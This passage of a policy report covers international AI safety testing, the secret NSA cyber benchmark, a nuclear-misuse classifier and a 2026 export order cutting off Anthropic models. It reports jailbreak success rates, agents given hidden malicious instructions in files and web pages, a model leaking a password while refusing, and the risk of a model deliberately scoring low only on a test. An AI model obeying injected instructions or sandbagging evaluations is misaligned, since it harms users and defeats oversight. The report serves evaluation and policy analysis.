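Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and they were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japan's tests, attempts to override one model's instructions worked 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

Because human grading is slow, the institutes also had a third model grade the answers. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. The overall Japanese rate understates how often it missed unacceptable answers. On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, humans found 81 of one model's answers and 30 of the other's unacceptable, and the AI judge passed 40 and 19 of these, respectively. It never failed an answer that humans had accepted.

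The automated judge often passed answers that opened with a warning, even when harmful content followed. In a French test, it also passed an answer in which a model refused to reveal a secret password but told the user that it was not "Delta012", which was the password. A country that relied on the automated scores would have thought the models safer than they were. Finding these errors required speakers of each language.

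A separate part of the exercise tested Mistral Large's hacking ability. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that Britain ran a public benchmark called Cybench and an internal one that France had developed, making more than 130,000 attempts in total. Japan and South Korea translated the cyber tests, and the United States contributed analysis. The network published no scores from France's benchmark, which is probably the most sensitive thing that members are publicly known to have exchanged.

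### Agents that fail for two reasons

The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists every member except the United States as a participant. Singapore led tests of fraud and data leaks in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file or web page with a hidden malicious instruction.

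The agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average, well below the scores for conversation in the previous exercise. An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing an innocent request or using a tool incorrectly. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed because the agent couldn't carry them out. A more capable agent might pass more of the innocent tasks but also do more damage when it obeyed a malicious request.

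AI judges did worse here than with conversations. They disagreed with humans about 23% and 28% of the time, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

Britain led the cyber tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the AI Office's role. The three institutes gave two open models hacking puzzles from two benchmarks and varied one setting at a time. The United States didn't take part, but the institutes used published code from its CAISI for one of the benchmarks.

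Most changes, such as rewording the instructions or removing a tool, had no significant effect. Repeating the tests mattered more. In ten attempts at each of the 79 puzzles in the easier benchmark, one model solved 45 of them only some of the time, so a tester who tried each puzzle once could easily have missed an ability the model had.

The two accounts disagree on one result. Seah and colleagues found that a setting called temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt "Model E" and barely affected "Model F". The British institute's summary reverses the two models. Seah and colleagues' full report is probably right, since it includes the underlying graphs and a possible explanation. Outsiders could spot the inconsistency only because the network published both accounts.

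South Korea and Singapore later jointly tested agents on more realistic office and customer-service tasks, according to Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*.

### What the July 2026 guidance settles

The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice document. It is meant for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks and grade the answers automatically. In NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the members agree that evaluators should:

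- decide what a test is for, and exactly what it measures, before running it;
- grade every model by the same rules;
- use different questions for improving the prompts and for the final score;
- check an AI judge against human graders on a representative sample;
- keep full logs, including the model version, the company hosting it and all the settings;
- report uncertainty, and look for signs that the model cheated or recognised the test.

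The rule about separate questions is meant to prevent what the network calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. If testers keep adjusting a prompt until the model does well on certain questions, its score on those questions will be too high. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and the rest for the final score.

This makes scores on small benchmarks less precise. With 200 questions, only 40 to 60 would remain for the final score. A model that answered 40 of 50 correctly would score 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. That margin is wider than the gap between the British and American reading scores in 2024.

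The guidance would probably have helped the institutes find the cause of the maths discrepancy sooner, because everyone would have recorded the settings. It wouldn't have removed the reading gap, because it allows prompts to vary with the purpose of the test. The British and American teams could both have followed it and still ended up 9.4 points apart, though readers of their reports would have known why.

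The members' guidance doesn't cover attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a human attacker, or tests of how a model tends to behave. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so the ten members have agreed on how to produce a score but not on what score should worry a government. They plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

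### The members' defence ties with the United States

| Member | Tie | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | ANZUS treaty, 1951 | Treaty ally |
| Canada | NATO | Treaty ally |
| France | NATO | Treaty ally |
| Japan | Mutual security treaty, 1960 | Treaty ally |
| South Korea | Mutual defence treaty, 1953 | Treaty ally |
| United Kingdom | NATO | Treaty ally |
| Kenya | "Major non-NATO ally" since 2024, with no promise of defence | Designated partner |
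| Singapore | "Major Security Cooperation Partner" under a 2005 agreement | Designated partner |
| European Union | None of its own, though 23 of its 27 countries are in NATO | None as a body |

Six of America's nine partners in the network are treaty allies, and none is a rival. This could be a result of alliance policy, or the first countries to build testing institutes could have happened to be American allies.

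The timing only partly supports the second explanation. Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada had announced institutes before the network first met in November 2024, and the EU had its AI Office. But South Korea's institute opened a few days after the meeting, France launched INESIA in early 2025, and Australia announced its institute in late 2025. India announced an institute in January 2025 but still isn't a member of the network.

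Alliance policy doesn't explain the network's membership well either. Most NATO countries are not members in their own right, and neither is New Zealand, which belongs to the Five Eyes. Kenya is a member, although the United States has no duty to defend it.

Summit diplomacy most likely explains the network's membership. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on AI safety science. They included Germany, Italy and all the network's members except Kenya. The organisers had mostly invited rich democracies that already worked together, and most of those are American allies. So alliances probably influenced the list through habit and trust, rather than as a condition of entry.

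Alliances may matter more for who joins the network next. In February 2026, NIST, the American standards agency, stated in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* that CAISI takes part in the network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That aim would make it hard to admit China.

The "middle powers" that Britain talks of working with are largely its existing allies. In April 2026, Liz Kendall named three partners, France, Germany and Canada, all of which are in NATO. According to Reuters, she also said that working with them should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States, home to five companies that control about 70% of the world's AI computing power.

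### What the network can share without secrecy

Because the joint tests used released models and mostly public questions, no one needed a security clearance, a release marking or a disclosure decision to take part. Kenya could contribute fraud scenarios and receive the same results as France. Anyone can use the testing software, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Every page of the guidance is marked "OFFICIAL", a label for routine government information that doesn't prevent publication.

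Companies outside the network can also build on its work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief on testing for weapons and hacking risks in several languages, refers to the February 2025 exercise.

But the institutes don't share everything, even about open models. When they reported safety scores from the 2025 exercises, they replaced the models' names with letters. A hospital in Nairobi can learn that one model scored much worse than another in Kiswahili, but it can't tell which one to avoid.

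The network's published tests also don't cover unreleased models or whether a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, which are the subjects governments worry about most. NIST reported that the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, but they did so as a pair rather than through the network.

In February 2026 the network's members still listed what evaluators should share as an open question, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The Canadian institute later proposed an answer in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry, ISED. It recommends openness by default, with different information for three audiences. The public would get the methods, the results and their limits. Trusted governments, including the network's members,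 could also get jailbreak methods through secure channels. Developers would get the full details of flaws in their own models.

This division is sensible, but the middle tier would be the hard part to achieve. No public security agreement covers all ten members, and some of their governments would need to trust each other much more than they do now. If the network began to handle dangerous findings, it would also face disclosure rules it now avoids. Pairs of members can use other channels, as Britain and Canada now do through the Five Eyes.

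### Should China be included?

The network's tests show one disadvantage of leaving countries out. Canadian staff assessed the models in Cantonese and Telugu, languages spoken mainly in China and India. They judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some of the prompts no longer made sense. One was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has expired in Canada. A single native speaker graded all the Telugu answers.

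Chinese companies also develop advanced models that people use in many other countries. China set up a counterpart to the foreign institutes in 2025. If Chinese testers discover a dangerous flaw in one of these models, the network's members would want to know, but they currently have no joint channel for hearing about it.

The main objection is that safety research can help a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three dangers: cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that verification (ways to check that a country is keeping its promises about AI) and shared protocols may be suitable areas for rivals to cooperate.

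The July 2026 guidance is close to a shared protocol, and Chinese testers can already download it. Chinese membership would matter for what the institutes exchange in private. During the joint tests, they shared logs and unpublished code, and France supplied its internal hacking benchmark. Experience in getting the best hacking performance out of a model helps attackers as well as testers.

Members might also become less frank. In 2024 Singapore let two other governments look through its code to find out why its score was too low. Institutes may be less willing to allow that with a rival's officials present, and finding such errors is a major reason for testing together.

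These are good reasons not to make China a full member now, but weaker reasons not to invite it to a single exercise that uses only released models and public questions, with each country running its own tests and publishing its own logs. The exercise would show whether Chinese testers get the same scores as everyone else, and would reveal little that isn't already public. The political risk may be larger than the technical one, because the United States could leave the network in response, and its help is worth more than one extra set of scores.

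India would be an easier addition. It isn't an American rival, and it could supply many more Telugu and Hindi speakers.

The expert panel that advises on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* is a wider forum for discussing published science. Thirty countries, including China, can nominate members, as can the UN, the EU and the OECD, according to the report. The panel reviews evidence that others have produced and doesn't run tests.

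## The classified US benchmark for frontier models

CAISI represents the United States in the network of institutes, but it no longer leads the evaluation of how well AI models can hack. In June 2026 President Trump gave that job to the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency, and made the tests secret.

He did this in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, two months after Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do. The spy agencies and the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had disagreed about who should test models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). CAISI had more experience of testing commercial models. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations before release. The NSA presumably knows more about how governments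 break into computers.

### Who builds the test and who gets the model early

Section 3 of the order covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or might act against its instructions. In the text published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process has five steps:

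1. The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security develop a "classified benchmarking process". The NSA does the Pentagon's share of the work. The departments have to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but NIST doesn't lead any of it.
2. The Director of the NSA decides the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director consults several officials first, but NIST isn't on that list.
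3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold.
4. If the model does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
5. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the order come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as many accounts say. The order does not limit how long the partners can have a model before the public does. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the cut would let developers take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

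Developers can skip the last three steps, and the order rules out a mandatory licence, but they can't avoid the NSA's judgement. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that developers can decline the program but not the label.

The order is less clear about who judges each model. Read literally, it has the NSA Director decide the threshold and lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether their model meets it. The law firm Ropes & Gray interprets the order as also giving the Director the final decision on individual models, which is probably how it works in practice.

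The departments are supposed to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order defines neither "researchers" nor "appropriate", and its closing provisions create no right to enforce it in court. A developer might learn that its model is covered but not which tests led to that decision. British testers could count as researchers, since the clause isn't limited to Americans. But they would still need an American disclosure decision, as in the water-plant example, because the order leaves classification law unchanged.

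### No provision for allies

The order doesn't mention any foreign government or alliance. It lists the kinds of organisation that should get help with cyber defence, all of them American: federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

The order doesn't exclude allies either. A "trusted partner" could in principle be a British water company or a Canadian ministry. The order also preserves agencies' existing powers, so the NSA could pass a test result to Britain through Five Eyes channels. There is no public evidence of whether it has done so.

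Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that when the White House finished the details in August, it was still unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners. The EU declined to comment and Britain didn't respond. Two months later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the rules stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

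Such a ban would hurt allies more than leaving them off the partner list, because it would also stop them from running their own tests on an unreleased model.

### A seven-page framework

The order required a "voluntary framework" setting out how developers would take part. The White House said it had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline but wouldn't disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

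Officials presented the final version to companies in early August and didn't let anyone scan or photograph it. A month later the companies were still relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a report on the missing rules for incidents. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended those meetings:

- A covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but the framework defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on its contents.
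- Open models, which anyone can download, are outside it.
- The government keeps the models in high-security environments and logs everyone who uses them.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, which leaves little time to fix whatever the tests find.
- There is no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before its release.

The framework leaves out open models, but the NSA can still run the benchmark on them. It can download an open Chinese model and test it without asking anyone. Allies would want the results too, since their own citizens can download the same model, and the NSA could share those results without having to protect a developer's confidential information.

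Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, sued to obtain the framework on 1 September. Writing for the nonprofit, Allen (2026) objects in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get access. The government first handed over 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October, the government refused to release any part of the remaining 30 records, although it had reached an agreement with the nonprofit in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

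Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index of records that came with the refusal. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The government argues, among other things, that disclosing the withheld information could cause "grave damage to national security". For this, it relies on an exemption that covers only properly classified information, but Constantin reported in August that the framework itself was not classified. That report may have been wrong, or officials may have classified the document later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the question.

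### What is known of its use

The index is also the best evidence that the government is using the system. Between 25 June and 17 September, officials sent 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners who could get a covered model before its release. The first went out more than a month before the framework was finished.

The starting date fits OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6, but the link is only a plausible guess because Bot Mutiny's summary doesn't name any models. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

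The government said it withheld the messages because the partners came from developers' confidential customer lists. If the partners were chosen that way, a foreign hospital or ministry that isn't already a customer has little chance of early access, whatever its government's relations with Washington.

In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). By early December the government had apparently not published a list of covered models, a threshold or any scores.

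### Which parts need to be secret?

The order classifies the whole benchmarking process, but the usual reasons for secrecy apply to different parts of it.

One reason for secrecy is that developers could train on published questions, by accident or on purpose. This justifies hiding the questions but not the overall score, because a model can't learn the answers to 50 hacking tasks from the fact that an earlier model solved 30 of them. Hiding the questions also doesn't require classification, since a testing institute can keep them private without making it a crime to reveal them, as universities do with exam papers.

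A developer could read even unpublished questions in its logs if the NSA tests the model on the developer's servers. To keep the questions from the developer, the agency would need to run the model on computers it controls, which may be one purpose of the high-security environments.

Another reason is that the material could help attackers. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that detailed offensive benchmarks could give them a "roadmap" for evaluating or improving their own systems. A criminal group training a model to break into banks, for example, could use the benchmark to measure its progress. But it can already download public hacking benchmarks such as Cybench, so the added danger depends on how much better the NSA's questions are.

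Detailed results can be more dangerous than the benchmark's questions. An attacker who reads "The model broke into this brand of pump controller in nine minutes" learns which model to use and which target to choose. The manufacturer can remove much of that danger by fixing the flaw, so the case for keeping such a result secret weakens with time. A general result, such as "this model can take over a poorly defended company network without help", is much less useful to an attacker, especially once the model is on sale and anyone can try it.

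The best argument for classification in the strict sense is that some tests may use secret methods. The NSA might check whether a model can rediscover a software flaw that the agency found and has not disclosed. Publishing that question, or a list showing that the model passed the test for a certain program, would reveal the flaw. An overall score that combines the question with 49 others would not reveal it.

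Keeping the threshold secret is harder to justify. A developer that knew the threshold could weaken a model just enough to stay below it, but that is a good outcome if the weakening is real. The danger is a model that does badly only on the test, and hiding the questions protects against that better than hiding the threshold. A very specific threshold could reveal which defences the United States considers weak, so the NSA might have to describe it in general terms. Companies already publish such descriptions, including OpenAI's definition of its highest cybersecurity risk level, which its Astra model reached in September, according to Axios.

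| Reason for secrecy | Questions | Threshold | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers could train on the test | Hide them | Little reason to hide it | Hide answers to individual questions |
| Attackers could use the material | Hide the ones that are better than public tests | Publish in general terms | Hide details until someone fixes the flaws |
| Some tests use secret methods | Classify those questions | Hide only wording that reveals a method | Classify results for those questions |
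| Developers' trade secrets | Little reason to hide them | No reason to hide it | Hide some technical details |

None of these reasons supports hiding how a developer joins the programme, how officials choose trusted partners, or whether an ally may apply. A few sentences in the seven-page framework may be sensitive, but officials could black those out and publish the rest.

### One agency sets the standard and judges by it

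Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that no outside expert can catch errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security engineering centre or MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

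The research centres already have secure buildings and do AI and cyber security work for the agencies involved, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu acknowledges that the extra step takes time and resources but considers this manageable.

This would be an improvement, because a second technical team is likely to find mistakes in a new test. But the assessors would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds several of these centres. They would also be American organisations with American clearances, so involving them wouldn't let allies see any more than before. The published criteria are the more useful half of the proposal for allies. A Norwegian power company, for example, could read them to find out whether it had any chance of early access.

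Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will pass the threshold, and that the public can't comment on the criteria as it can on most federal standards. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* notes that most of a developer's staff don't have security clearances. Even if the developer gets an explanation, the engineers who could correct a dangerous ability may not be allowed to read it.

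Smaller companies have even less information. Most open-source developers missed the preview of the framework, and Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours large firms. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, goes further and calls the arrangement a licensing system in disguise. It argues that OpenAI had the June export order against Anthropic's models in mind when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later. It also says officials could use secret rules to favour a political ally or punish a critic without anyone finding out. There is no evidence that they have done so, but outsiders couldn't easily check.

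*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, defends the benchmark, calling a government test of when a model becomes dangerous a "sturdier foundation" for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order on AI. This is a good argument for having a government benchmark, but it holds only if the benchmark measures danger accurately, which nobody outside the government can confirm.

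The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies two practical problems. The system will have gaps if a major developer declines to take part, and collecting details of unreleased models on federal computers gives hackers a tempting target.

Some developers outside the United States will probably decline to take part. Ropes & Gray warns that handing a model to a foreign spy agency could raise security concerns in the developer's home country. If a French company let INESIA but not the NSA test its new model, the United States would have to ask France about that model, and France would have to ask the United States about American ones.

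CAISI could offset some of the secrecy by publishing its own evaluations. But on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the government had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If those reports are correct, outsiders lost a public source of test results in the same month that the classified benchmark began.

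### When a secret test and an allied test disagree

In an invented example, the NSA gives an unreleased model 50 secret hacking tasks. The model completes 30 (60%), which is above the secret threshold of 50%, so the NSA Director declares it covered. Britain's AISI tests the same model on 80 tasks of its own. The model completes 24 (30%), and AISI concludes that the model is no more dangerous than those already on sale.

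If the two sets of tasks were equally hard, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times. The American tasks may instead be easier, or they may concern industrial equipment while the British ones concern websites. The Americans may have given the model better tools or more attempts. One team may have tested an earlier version or left the safeguards on, or one of the tests may have a bug.

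If AISI sends the Americans its tasks, they can narrow down the cause of the gap by running the British test with their own tools. If the model again scores about 30%, the tasks probably explain the gap. If it scores 55%, the British team probably didn't elicit the model's full ability.

The British can't do the same with the US result. They may know only that the model is covered, without the score, the tasks or the threshold, so they can't even calculate how surprising the disagreement is.

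Neither country can find out whether an independent team would get 60% on the American test. Suppose the NSA's software counts an attack as a success whenever the target computer stops responding, even if the model crashed it by accident. A British engineer with the logs might notice this in an afternoon. The institutes found the error in Singapore's maths score this way. Without such a check, the British don't know whether they have missed a dangerous ability, and the Americans don't know whether they are holding back a harmless model. Another team inside the NSA might find the bug, but it would be more likely than a British team to rely on the software and assumptions that caused it.

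The two governments could solve most of this without publishing anything. The NSA could clear 20 of its less sensitive tasks for release to Britain and keep the other 30 secret. Both teams could then run the 20 tasks on the same model. If their scores agree, their tools and methods are probably not the cause, and they can look at how the remaining tasks differ. South Korea would gain nothing from this unless the NSA cleared the same tasks for it.

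### A nuclear filter built from secret knowledge

In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency in charge of the country's nuclear weapons, built an AI system to recognise conversations in which someone is trying to get help with a nuclear weapon. The system, a classifier that sorts text into categories, let them use secret knowledge outside government without publishing it.

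This is difficult because much of the same physics appears in questions about power stations and cancer treatment. The NNSA knows which details matter for a weapon but can't publish them. Anthropic has the conversations with its Claude models but didn't want to give its users' private messages to the government. The two organisations worked around both problems:

1. NNSA experts, who had been testing Claude since 2024, wrote a list of warning signs that separate dangerous conversations from harmless ones, in a form they could show to Anthropic's engineers.
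2. The engineers used the list to build the classifier.
3. Anthropic made up hundreds of test prompts, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA.
4. NNSA experts checked whether the classifier had sorted them correctly, and the engineers made corrections.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifier was about 96% accurate in preliminary tests. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. These figures imply that roughly three quarters of the prompts were harmful.

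In real use almost all conversations are harmless, so the false alarm rate matters most, but the test measured it least well. If there were 300 prompts, only about 75 were harmless. Making no mistakes on 75 prompts is consistent with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 4%, or as many as 40,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations about nuclear topics. Once the classifier was running, Anthropic found some false alarms when news from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons. It dealt with them by having a system review flagged conversations together, with more context.

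The warning signs, the test prompts and the NNSA's findings about Claude's knowledge stayed private. An outside physicist therefore can't check whether the warning signs cover the right subjects, or whether the 5.2% of harmful prompts that got through were trivial or serious.

Anthropic promised to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Those developers could repeat the steps, but they would need an agency like the NNSA to supply the list. Britain and France have nuclear weapons experts who could write their own lists. Countries without such experts can still benefit because the classifier also screens conversations on Claude, including those of users in Seoul or Nairobi who have no security clearance.

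## June 2026: a US export order shuts allies out of two models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order that set up the classified benchmark, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The ban lasted 18 days and applied equally to British and Russian nationals.

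### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released the models on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Mythos has fewer safeguards.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, and it took effect immediately, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

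| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Still off | Commerce approves its return to selected US organisations |
| 30 June | Export controls end | Export controls end, but foreign partners are still waiting |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Talks continue on adding other American and foreign partners |

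Some accounts date the partial return of Mythos to 30 June, but Anthropic dates the approval to 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that matches Anthropic's date. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a Semafor report that more than 100 American institutions were on the list.

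Lutnick's letter also exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and of the listed organisations. So from 26 June, a British citizen working for a listed American power company could use Mythos 5, but a British official in London could not. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

### Why the order made no exception for allies

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a fixed set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the licence requirement to every "foreign person" worldwide. Export law defines a foreign person as anyone who isn't a US citizen or lawful resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The requirement therefore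 covers NATO allies' citizens unless officials write an exception.

The order made no exception for allies. *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the British prime minister's office asked for a British exception and was told there was "zero chance". The AUKUS exemption did not help because it applies to the arms rules, and Commerce was using the dual-use rules. Anthropic could have applied for individual licences to serve allies, but the order took effect before it could have obtained any.

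Foreign staff inside American companies lost access because of the "deemed export" rule, which put a Canadian engineer in Seattle in the same legal position as one in Toronto. The rule also applied to software that uses a model in the background. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for internal tools and automated agents that might pass a foreign employee's request to one of the two models.

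Commerce may not have had the legal power to impose these controls. Its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts. Congress is considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it. Fable's users receive its answers but not its weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on enough of its answers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

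The answer also affects allied testing. If using a model over the internet is an export, a British institute's remote test of an unreleased American model is one too, and Commerce can stop it with a letter to the developer.

### The case for the order

A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, triggered the order. Anthropic tried to reproduce their results on other models and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the report's single demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

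Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but other researchers who had the Amazon report could check it because the comparison models were still available. If the finding is right, a determined attacker could get everything in the report despite the order.

The government's concerns went beyond one report. An administration official told Axios that officials had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. The official also said the model needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export control at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026).

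This argument has some merit. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, and Fable is the same model with safeguards added. The company also expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, though nobody had yet. A government with unpatched systems could reasonably want a few weeks' delay before the public got a model like that. Mayer Brown calls the order's worldwide reach unprecedented but accepts that the finding of a military-intelligence risk has a factual basis.

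An exception for allies would also have been hard to enforce for Fable, because a company that can't check nationality has no way to distinguish a user in Manchester from a Russian officer with a British account.

This reasoning is much weaker for Mythos 5. Its users were a small number of organisations that Anthropic had already vetted, so the company knew who they were. Commerce could have let the allied organisations keep their access, much as it let American ones return two weeks later.

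One reason it didn't may be procedural. Kessler said the letter had no interagency review and didn't need one. An ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but State and Defense, which manage most of America's relations with its allies, didn't have to approve the order cutting those allies off.

Kessler pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models. Its testers tried both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic, rather than CAISI, published this finding. Allies therefore had to rely on the company's word about whether the danger had been real and whether the fix had worked.

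### The experts' letter

On 14 June more than 100 cyber security experts and executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the order, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers worked for companies including Nvidia, Adobe, Google and Sophos. They argued that it was dangerous to take the best tools "away from defenders without a good reason" while Chinese models were improving quickly.

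Some signers worked for Glasswing partners, so they had a commercial interest in getting the models back. They also knew better than most people what the models could do for defenders. Their argument was strongest for Mythos 5, which existed to help organisations repair their software. The argument depended on attackers having other models to choose from, a fact Anthropic also stressed.

### Losing a tool and losing a test subject

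The letter was mainly about using the models, but the order, as reported, made no exception for testing them. A hospital in Lyon that loses Fable can switch to an older Claude model or another company's product and probably get most of its work done, but a testing institute that loses Mythos 5 has no substitute, because tests of an older model don't show what the newer one can do.

There is good evidence that the order took away allies' ability to evaluate the two models. Anthropic said on the day of the order that Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. After that day, further British work on either model would have needed a licence. Meanwhile, CAISI could test the new safeguards Anthropic developed during the shutdown. There is no mention in the public accounts of any foreign institute doing the same before Fable returned.

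Independent researchers lost Fable as well, including American ones, because Anthropic had turned it off for everybody. They had had three days with it.

The evidence that the order stopped a particular evaluation is much weaker. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restricting foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that governments need in a shared crisis. That is plausible, but the article doesn't identify a test that had to stop. Allied institutes could keep working on results they had already collected. According to SC Media, the Glasswing programme's roughly 200 members had been using an earlier version, Mythos Preview. Some may still have had it, since Anthropic said the order affected only the two new models.

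The eighteen-day gap was short for a research programme, but it fell in the first weeks after a release, when test results are most useful to a government deciding what to warn its hospitals and banks about. Nobody outside Washington knew at the time that it would be short. An institute planning a three-month study of a model now has to allow for losing access halfway through.

### ENISA's three-month wait

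In June, ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, had an offer of access but no working access yet. It is therefore not a clear example of an ally being cut off, although it is often cited as one.

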